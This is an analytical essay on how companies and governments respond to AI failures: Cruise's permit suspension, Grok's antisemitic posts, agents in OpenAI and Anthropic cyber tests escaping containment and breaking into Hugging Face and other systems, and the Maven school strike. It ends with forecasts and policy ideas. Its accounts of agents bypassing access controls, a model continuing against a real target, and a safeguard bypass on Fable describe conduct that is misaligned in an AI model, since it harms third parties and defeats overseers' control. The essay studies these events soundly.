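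California requires a permit for driverless cars, so its Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) could stop Cruise in a day. On 24 October 2023 it suspended the company's permits to carry passengers and to test without a driver. In *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023), the department said that the vehicles were not safe for the public and that the company had misrepresented safety information. According to KQED, the DMV complained that Cruise had not disclosed the full details of a collision. Cruise replied that it had shared its material promptly. A year later, in an agreement with federal prosecutors, it admitted filing a false report about the collision.

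Cruise stopped its driverless service nationwide within days. It could still test in California with a safety driver, and the DMV told it how to regain its suspended permits. But in December 2024 GM stopped funding the robotaxi business, on which it had spent more than $10 billion, citing the cost, the time required and the competition. GM moved the work into driver assistance for private cars, and in October 2025 it announced a system, due in 2028, that would let drivers take their eyes off the road.

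The software was only partly to blame. A human driver caused the first impact and fled, and a careful person driving the second car might not have stopped in time either. But that person would almost certainly have known that somebody was under the car and would not have driven on. People were responsible for the false report, and without it Cruise might have got its permits back sooner.

The DMV acted against one company, and its competitors kept going. Waymo, which belongs to Google's parent company, was selling more than 100,000 rides a week by August 2024 and more than 250,000 by April 2025. Tesla and Amazon's Zoox opened services in 2025, Tesla at first with an employee in each car. Waymo's researchers have reported that its cars have far fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in the same cities. The company did that analysis itself, but most of the government cases lacked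 such a comparison.

### Grok's antisemitic posts and the Pentagon contract

On 8 July 2025 Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic replies on the social network X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted some of the posts, temporarily took the chatbot offline and changed its instructions, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. Turkey banned it for insulting the country's president. xAI launched its next model, Grok 4, the day after the posts.

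xAI apologised that weekend and blamed an update containing "deprecated code". According to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'*, the company said the update had made the chatbot copy extremist posts by X's users. JNS reported that the update was live for 16 hours and that xAI denied the underlying model was at fault. xAI's explanation may be accurate, since a chatbot's answers depend on its instructions and the text it reads as well as on the model. But the model still wrote the posts, and one with firmer training might have refused regardless of its instructions. Blaming the update also suited xAI, which could delete an update in a day but could not retrain a model so quickly.

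On 14 July, six days after the antisemitic posts by xAI's Grok, the Pentagon's digital and AI office, CDAO (2025), announced contracts worth up to $200 million each with xAI, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The same day, xAI said that every federal office could now buy its products, Fortune (2025) reported. Jewish Democrats in the House of Representatives wrote to the defence secretary about the risk of using "a compromised product", according to Jewish Insider's *Jewish Democrats press Pentagon about Grok contract after antisemitic meltdown* (2025). Officials had presumably begun negotiating before the posts, so the xAI contract was not a response to them, but the posts were not enough to delay it.

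One agency seems to have reacted. Landymore, relaying a report in Wired, wrote that the General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchasing for federal agencies, quietly dropped Grok from a list of approved suppliers. An official then emailed colleagues that Grok needed to go back on "ASAP per the WH" (White House). The reason for the removal is uncertain. FedScoop reported that two sources believed the posts were to blame, and that GSA officials had earlier said a safety team was continuing to analyse Grok. By late September the GSA (2025) had signed an agreement offering Grok to agencies across the government.

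In March 2026 Senator Elizabeth Warren objected to a reported deal to allow Grok on classified systems. Warren (2026) cited press reports that the National Security Agency had found security problems in Grok that other models did not have, and an estimate that Grok had produced more than three million sexual images, including over 23,000 of children. Warren opposes the administration and relied on journalists, and outsiders cannot check a classified review. In May the Pentagon announced agreements with eight companies to put AI on its classified networks. One was SpaceX, which by then owned xAI, Grok's developer, but the announcement did not mention Grok.

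### Agents that got out of their tests

Before releasing a new model, AI companies test whether it can break into computer systems, so they know what safeguards it needs. During such tests in July 2026, OpenAI's models got past controls meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into some of OpenAI's own systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models and data. The models were working as agents, able to take many steps without a person directing them.

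OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) shows that the company missed earlier signs. In late May, one internal team saw agents reach the internet without permission. In early July, the agents' activity caused an outage, and security staff repaired the system and let the tests resume. The people leading that response did not know how significant the May observations were. OpenAI describes a failure to connect two pieces of information, unlike the Robodebt case, in which staff held back a brief containing bad news.

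Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. OpenAI traced it to its own models on 20 July and announced this the next day. It stopped the tests, locked away the internal model mainly responsible and delayed training runs for its most advanced models. Fortune (2026) reported that executives elsewhere in the industry demanded more detail. OpenAI published a technical report on 26 August, and two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own findings the same day. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot", a failure serious enough to alert people to a larger danger while they can still respond.

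OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that its Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations, in incidents going back to April. The two organisations Anthropic had reached had not noticed the break-ins. Anthropic stopped all its cybersecurity tests on the day the review began, published its account a week later and promised closer monitoring and stricter checks on contractors. OECD's *Anthropic AI Models Breach Security During Testing, Prompting Safety Overhaul* (2026) adds that the company temporarily halted training, but this summary is weaker evidence because it was written by software.

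The companies disagree about what kind of failure this was. OpenAI says its models acted against the goals of their tasks. Anthropic calls its incidents closer to an operational failure, because it had told the models they had no internet access when a configuration error had given them access. This explanation is persuasive for much of what happened, since a model that believes it is in an exercise will attack whatever it finds. It is less persuasive for the model that recognised a real company's systems and carried on, because a correct configuration would have prevented the harm without changing that behaviour. Anthropic's newest model stopped when it realised that its target was real, which is encouraging, but three incidents are too few to show a trend.

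Neither company gave up the tests for good, and there is a strong case for resuming them. Without them, a company would either release models whose abilities it doesn't understand or release none. The fix has to be better containment. OpenAI also kept developing models. Its August statement mentioned stronger safeguards for a forthcoming model called Astra, and by November the public could use GPT-6.2 Astra.

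No outside body could have stopped these tests the way the DMV stopped Cruise. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), relaying a Euronews report, says the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for information in October after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient. *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that formal investigations could open in December or January and that fines can reach 3% of yearly sales. The Commission has confirmed only that it is assessing the replies.

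The European Union's AI Act exempts research, and both incidents happened in tests before release. Constantin (2026) reported in *'AI must remain under human direction'* that lawyers disagree about whether the law applies. The Commission could argue that the companies failed to assess the risks of their own research. California avoided this problem with robotaxis by requiring permits for the tests, since they took place on public roads.

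### Maven and the school in Minab

The Maven Smart System, which the American company Palantir supplies, combines intelligence and helps US commanders choose targets. By July 2025 the Pentagon was also using it to give staff access to generative models, the kind behind chatbots, according to the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office.

The United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026. Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) reports that Maven helped the military strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, and that one strike killed about 120 children at a school in Minab. Press reports citing American officials blamed outdated intelligence, unheeded warnings and too much reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November.

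Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Palantir's Maven system reportedly ran Anthropic's Claude at the time of the strike. According to a June report in The Next Web, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that a human makes the final decision and that he did not know what part, if any, Claude had played.

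These accounts could all be true. If the records still listed the building as a military site, software could process them correctly and still propose a school as a target. An officer would then have to find the error, and speed makes that harder. A thousand targets in a day is one every 86 seconds. If 100 teams (an invented number) had shared the work equally around the clock, each target would have had 2.4 hours of one team's time for all the work, including checking the records. Knowing that a human made the final decision doesn't tell us much either, as the signatures on Australian aged care assessments showed. A record of what Maven displayed and what the officers checked would help, and the Pentagon has one.

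The deaths are therefore established, but it is still unclear what part, if any, the software played in them. The government could have paused Maven while it investigated, as regulators grounded the 737 MAX before they had fully explained the crashes. Instead, it widened the military's use of AI through the agreements of May 2026. In announcing them, the War Department said that more than 1.3 million of its personnel had used its AI platform, GenAI.mil, in five months. DW noted that the new tools would run on networks approved for information up to the secret level. Anthropic was not among the eight companies, but its absence was not a response to Minab, because it had fallen out with the Pentagon before the war over limits on military use of its models.

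### Product, company and industry

| Failure | Product | Company or department | Industry or wider government |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT update | Repair within days, replacement in August | Expansion | Continued growth |
| Cruise | Withdrawal | Driver assistance instead of robotaxis | Expansion by competitors |
| Grok's posts | Repair within days | Expansion into federal contracts | Expansion |
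| Agents in tests | Tests stopped, safeguards tightened | OpenAI has released a stronger model | EU investigations planned |
| Maven | No change made public | Expansion | More suppliers on classified networks |

As with governments, the right-hand column shows no organisation that clearly automated less, and automation was already growing before any of these failures. Delays are easier to see than a change in that trend, and OpenAI's postponed training runs are the clearest example.

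Cruise was the only product withdrawn altogether, and the only one that needed an outside body's permission to operate. The permit requirement doesn't fully explain the withdrawal, since GM could have met the DMV's conditions and had its own reasons to save money. But the suspension made Cruise bear the cost of waiting, much as Boeing had during the grounding of the 737 MAX.

The clearest difference between the companies and the governments is that the companies face competition. Waymo could carry the passengers that Cruise lost, but no rival tax authority was ready to take over Dutch childcare benefits. A company that pauses alone may lose customers without reducing the total amount of automation, which makes pausing less attractive. Losing customers to a competitor can also be a good outcome if the competitor's service is safer.

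What each organisation blamed affected what it changed. OpenAI blamed its training and changed how it approves models. xAI blamed a piece of code and removed it. Anthropic concentrated on its test environments and contractors, though it also promised more training to address the behaviour it disliked. The Pentagon has not publicly accepted any fault in Maven. The repairs of 2026 are at most a few months old, and an earlier repair that OpenAI made in early July did not last.

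## Predictions for failures of advanced AI

When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, some commentators called it a warning shot. People who worry about advanced AI have argued for years about what such an event would lead to. Some expect it to shock governments and companies into restraint, while others expect the developer to fix the fault and carry on, as most institutions in the earlier cases did.

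### The argument over warning shots

*Preparing for a warning shot* takes the hopeful view that pauses, limits on deployment and compulsory oversight, which look politically impossible today, may become open to discussion, though only after an incident has made the danger concrete. Events in the summer of 2026 gave this view some support. Peter Wallich, formerly of the UK government's AI Security Institute, called the break-in "a clear warning shot" in Kahn and Forlini (2026), *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot*. By the end of July, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition asking Washington to back an international way of slowing AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

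Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, explained in 2019 why useful warnings might never come. *What failure looks like* describes AI systems that seek influence and can gain it by seeming helpful:

1. People hand more work to the systems that behave well.
2. When a system fails in a small way, engineers fix or replace it.
3. The systems that remain include some that behave well only because people could still stop them.
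4. Once society could no longer recover from many systems failing together, those systems have no more reason to behave.

Christiano wrote that if engineers do well at step 2, there may be no medium-sized failures to learn from. The argument depends on training producing such systems, and he said he didn't know how often it would.

Buck Shlegeris, who runs the research group Redwood Research, doubted that it would in his 2024 essay *Would catching your AIs trying to escape convince AI developers to slow down or undeploy?* He wrote that colleagues could dismiss the attempt as one odd episode among millions of useful tasks and argue that competitors wouldn't wait. In *AI 2027*, a fictional forecast from 2025 by Daniel Kokotajlo and others, a company finds evidence that its best model is working against it. In one ending the company applies quick fixes and carries on because a Chinese competitor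 is close behind, and in the other it slows down.

OpenAI temporarily slowed down in 2026, which counts against Shlegeris's doubts. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the break-in had forced the company to pause training. But Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) also reports that OpenAI had found that an unreleased model, Astra, posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk, a level at which its existing safety policy required a pause. OpenAI said that Astra had played no part in the break-in and that the company's new safeguards were not a direct reaction to it. The policy may therefore have contributed as much to the pause as the break-in did.

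People also disagree about whether a given event is a warning. Holly Elmore, who campaigns for a pause in AI development, attacked hoping for small disasters in *The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* (2025). A commenter on the post quoted the writer Gwern's remark that one person's warning shot is another's "easily patched minor bug".

*Warning shots for AI existential risk* (2026) lists what an event would need to work as a warning shot. It has to be likely, come in time, happen suddenly, feel real and be surprising. People must also blame AI for it and turn against further AI development, and somebody must have a policy ready. The Hugging Face break-in was sudden, and OpenAI attributed it to its own models. But it injured nobody, and researchers had predicted such incidents for years. Some of the reaction favoured more AI. Hugging Face's staff had used a Chinese model to analyse the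 attack because American models refused, and its chief executive, Clem Delangue, concluded that defenders need open models without restrictions.

The same 2026 analysis uses Covid-19 as its main example of harm that did not lead to prevention. The pandemic caused 15–35 million extra deaths, yet governments have since done little to prepare for the next one. The comparison is only partly fair, because governments did act quickly against Covid-19 itself. Their neglect of the next pandemic resembles Australia's response to Robodebt, where Parliament applied the lessons mainly to debts.

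The most pessimistic view is in *Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online material for Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that an AI capable of killing everyone would not make a clumsy first attempt. Any survivable disaster would come from a weaker system, and people might then guard against only that kind of disaster. *Warning shots* (2026) gives a less gloomy reason not to wait, which is that concern about AI has grown very fast since the start of 2026 without any catastrophe. Both works call for frontier development to stop now, which is a reason for them to stress that waiting is unwise.

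### Seven predictions

The cases suggest seven predictions about failures that become visible between 2027 and 2030. Each percentage is a judgement of how likely the prediction is to hold for the next failure that meets its condition.

| Condition | Prediction | Confidence | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The failed product has competitors | The industry has more users two years later, even if the owner withdraws the product | 90% | Fewer people use such products |
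| A person could have checked the action that did the harm | The first new safeguard includes human approval | 55% | The owner adds only automated checks or changes only the model |
| A product in general use has no fallback or no organised victims, and nobody outside orders a halt | It is still running a month later | 80% | The owner withdraws it within the month |
| The errors earn or save the owner money | The harmful function runs until a court, regulator, auditor or legislature steps in | 70% | The owner ends it unprompted |
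| A legislature responds with a new law | Two years later the law permits similar systems on conditions | 80% | An outright ban is still in force |
| The owner's daily work has depended on the system for three years | The system outlasts the harmful function by at least two years | 75% | The owner shuts down the whole system sooner |
| A developer chooses to pause training or a release | It releases a more capable model within a year | 90% | No such model appears |

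One miss would not refute any of these predictions, but a few would. If a prediction is really 90% likely to hold each time, the chance of two or more misses in five failures is about 8%. For the prediction about human approval, at 55%, that chance is about 74%, so refuting it would take a longer run of misses.

The safest prediction is that institutions will keep expanding their use of AI, but it is also the least informative, since AI use was growing quickly before any of these failures. A better test of a failure's effect would be whether growth falls below forecasts made before the failure.

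Human approval seems more likely to become the rule for releases and large purchases than for an agent's individual steps. It is easy to announce and needs no new technology, and the Australian government, Michigan and Detroit all added it in some form after their automated systems failed. But OpenAI's new safeguards of August 2026 included more use of AI models to monitor other models, probably because agents act too quickly for people to check every step. The agents that attacked Hugging Face carried out tens of thousands of actions, and checking 20,000 actions for 30 seconds each would take one person 167 hours, or about a month of full-time work.

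England's exam-grading algorithm had a fallback and organised victims, and it ended in four days. Oregon dropped its child welfare tool two weeks after a press investigation, so publicity can sometimes replace an organised campaign. The prediction does not cover pilots, which an institution can end quietly, as Amsterdam did, or cases like Cruise, whose robotaxis stopped because California could suspend the company's permit.

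Institutions find it harder to give up errors that bring in money, as Robodebt, MiDAS and the Dutch benefits system showed. The closest equivalent in advanced AI may be a chatbot that flatters people to keep them talking. Confidence in this prediction is only 70% because OpenAI removed its flattering update within days, without being ordered to. That update embarrassed the company immediately, though, and milder flattery that users enjoy might last much longer.

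Laws passed after a scandal tend to regulate how agencies automate. Australia, the Netherlands and Britain have all passed or promised such laws. New Orleans instead banned facial recognition, but partly repealed the ban 19 months later, which is why the prediction covers two years.

Dependence will matter more as AI takes over more work. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano imagined society delegating its work to the equivalent of 100 billion AI employees. People would then have no other way to get the work done, and the AI systems could resist attempts to undo the change. Even without such resistance, MiDAS stayed in use for 11 years after its automatic fraud findings ended, and the Post Office still uses Horizon.

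Pauses have been short so far. On 28 September 2026 OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it "didn't quite meet the bar", as Beaumont (2026) reported in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. The company had paused training of its most advanced models the week before. By November the public could use GPT-6.2 Astra. A short pause can still be useful if the developer uses it to fix the problem, but people outside OpenAI can't easily tell whether OpenAI did so.

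### How far welfare systems resemble advanced AI

Most of the evidence comes from public agencies that ran fairly simple software. Advanced AI differs in five ways, and some of them make expansion more likely than the cases suggest.

Competition is the first, and it involves countries as well as companies. The employees' petition said that no single company could slow down alone. Suppose, with invented payoffs, that two companies must each decide whether to pause:

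| | B pauses | B continues |
|---|---|---|
| A pauses | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| A continues | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

Whatever B does, A gets one point more by continuing than by pausing, and the same is true for B. Both therefore continue and get 1 each, although they would get 3 each if both paused. A penalty of 2 for continuing would make pausing the better choice. If B pauses, A would get 3 by pausing and 2 by continuing, and if B continues, A would get 0 by pausing and −1 by continuing. Governments could impose such a penalty on companies, but nobody can easily impose one on governments. China and the United States agreed in September 2026 to set up a channel for handling AI incidents. Days later, President Trump asked why he would want to cooperate further while America was ahead, according to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord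 to 'self-police' AI development* (2026).

A developer's own systems can also harm it, which favours restraint. Robodebt's errors cost the government nothing for years, whereas OpenAI's agents broke into OpenAI's own systems. Legal claims also came quickly. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that OpenAI faced a class action over the break-in by the end of September. Anthropic warned investors of unpredictable legal claims in the prospectus for its stock market listing. But a company can't lose more than it is worth, and a very large accident could cause far greater losses for everyone else.

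Developers can also change a model quickly, as OpenAI did after an update made its model flatter users. Quick repairs reduce harm, but they also remove the pressure to ask whether the system should exist. A company that fixes every fault within a week may never face a long inquiry like the one that exposed Robodebt.

The cause of an AI failure is often harder to establish than the cause of a failure in a simpler automated system. Anyone with a payslip could check a Robodebt calculation, but months after the strike on the school in Minab, it was still unclear what part, if any, the software had played. When the 2026 analysis of warning shots appeared, investigators had not confirmed whether AI contributed to the July 2026 cyberattack that disrupted water utilities in Minnesota. The analysis predicts the same difficulty with an engineered pandemic, because scientists still dispute where Covid-19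 came from. When the cause is uncertain, institutions can blame something other than AI.

Finally, some failures of advanced AI might leave no chance to respond, whereas courts, journalists and officials could act after every failure described here. If, for illustration, each new generation of models carried a 2% risk of an unrecoverable failure, the risk over ten generations would be 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%, and any generations that passed safely before a disaster would look like proof of safety. The cases include no unrecoverable failures, so they can't show how likely one is, but they do suggest that learning from failures is slow even when the failures are survivable.

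### Accidents that did hold a technology back

Some accidents have had a much larger effect. The German airship *Hindenburg* caught fire in New Jersey in May 1937 and killed 36 people in front of newsreel cameras, and regular passenger travel by airship never resumed. But only one company still ran such a service, ocean liners could take its passengers immediately, and airliners were about to cross the Atlantic. Britain had already given up its large airships after a crash in 1930, while Germany kept flying its own.

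Nuclear power in the United States is a closer parallel, because it was a growing industry with government support. A reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down in March 1979. About 140,000 people left the area, although the accident released little radiation. Regulators then authorised no new plant construction until 2012, according to *What will be AI's Challenger disaster* (2025). The accident wasn't the only cause, since utilities had already been cancelling reactors as costs rose and demand for electricity slowed. But companies finished many of the plants they had begun, and American nuclear output roughly doubled over the next decade. An accident can therefore stop new projects while the existing system keeps growing.

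The Chernobyl explosion in 1986 spread fallout across Europe. Within five months, countries agreed on two binding treaties, one on reporting nuclear accidents and one on helping countries respond to them. They could move that fast because the International Atomic Energy Agency already had experts and member countries on both sides of the Cold War. Italy voted against nuclear power in 1987 and closed its last reactors by 1990, while France kept building reactors.

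The sedative thalidomide caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children. Its German manufacturer withdrew it in November 1961, and a year later American law began requiring companies to prove that a new drug worked before selling it. The pharmaceutical industry kept growing under the stricter rules. American regulators even approved thalidomide in 1998 for a complication of leprosy, with strict precautions against pregnancy.

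Only the airship industry all but disappeared. These accidents are also famous because they had large effects, so they make such effects seem more common than they are, just as lists of cancelled software overstate how often agencies cancel software. Still, they show the conditions that restraint requires. The harm was physical, and people could trace it to one technology. Substitutes existed, and in nuclear power and medicine a regulator could refuse permission.

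Advanced AI currently has weaker regulators and far more money behind it. Axios put the share of the American stock market tied to AI at roughly 40%. However, if a failure killed many people and plainly came from AI, 90% confidence that institutions would keep expanding its use would be too high, and 70% seems more reasonable.

### What would make withdrawal easier

It is easiest to preserve a fallback before anyone needs it. An insurer that gives its claims to AI agents could keep sending a random 5% to human staff. The staff would stay in practice, and the insurer could see how the agents compare with people, which the Australian government still can't show for its aged care tool. If the agents failed, the staff couldn't take on 20 times their normal work, so the insurer would also need a plan for which claims to handle first. AI developers can preserve a fallback more easily, by keeping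 the last safe model ready to run.

Stopping conditions work best when an institution agrees to them before it has money or reputations at stake. OpenAI's "Critical" threshold is the strongest example so far, because it led to what Fortune described as the company's first pause of this kind. But OpenAI wrote the rule and can change it. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August that the company intended to do so while its largest planned training run of that type stayed on hold. The new rules could be stricter, which comparing the old and new thresholds would show. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Q&A* instead proposes a five-level severity scale to help governments decide when to pause and intervene.

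Someone outside the institution also needs the power to halt a system. The United States used such a power in June 2026 without a licensing law. After Amazon found a way around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable model, the government placed temporary export controls on Fable and its unrestricted counterpart, Mythos. Kahn and Forlini report that Anthropic had to disable both for everyone, including its own staff. The government lifted the controls two weeks later, after Anthropic strengthened the safeguards. Like the grounding of the 737 MAX, the controls made the company bear the cost of waiting. But export controls are a clumsy way to judge safety, and companies can't know in advance what will trigger them. Wallich also noted that most AI rules don't cover what developers do with models internally, which is where the break-ins of 2026 began.

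A duty to report incidents would reveal more failures. Anthropic found break-ins by its own models only after OpenAI's disclosure in July prompted it to look. Congressman Greg Casar called for mandatory disclosure the same week. Public monitors can't replace mandatory reporting, because they depend on what companies and journalists publish, as the OECD's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After AI Agent Hacks Hugging Face* (2026) did. Reports would also need to describe near misses, since OpenAI's staff had seen agents reach the internet weeks before the Hugging Face break-in.

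### The White House accord as a test

On 29 September 2026, President Trump, the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, and the president of OpenAI signed a voluntary accord. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to review the results. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but Duball found no mechanism to enforce it. The accord says it may make sense to turn these steps into law over time.

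In December the companies accepted deadlines, which Stan (2026) lists in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'*. By 31 December each must form a safety monitoring team, hire an auditor and publish a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027 each must have minimum standards for those controls, and will aim to convene its board committee. The controls should stop models from accessing systems "in unexpected ways", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, so they respond directly to the break-ins. Stan notes that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

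The accord fits the prediction that institutions add oversight before they withdraw a system, since it adds reviewers but gives none of them the power to stop anything. Writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, Londono (2026) welcomed the accord in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* as a path to self-regulation that leaves some questions open. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asked who would audit the auditors. Desai's firm sells such audits and would gain from stricter requirements, but the question is fair when the company under review chooses and pays its auditor.

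American nuclear operators faced a similar choice after Three Mile Island. In December 1979 they set up their own inspection body, which embarrassed the worst operators in front of their peers by comparing every plant's performance. It worked alongside a federal regulator that could close a plant. The accord has no such regulator, and the companies have not said whether they will share their auditors' findings.

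At least four of the six companies will probably announce an auditor by the end of January (perhaps an 85% chance), but there is perhaps a 20% chance that any of them publicly delays a model during 2027 because of an auditor's finding. A delay wouldn't by itself show that the accord works, since OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra the day before the signing because its own researchers objected. It would be better evidence if a company's own staff approved a release and the company delayed it because an auditor objected.
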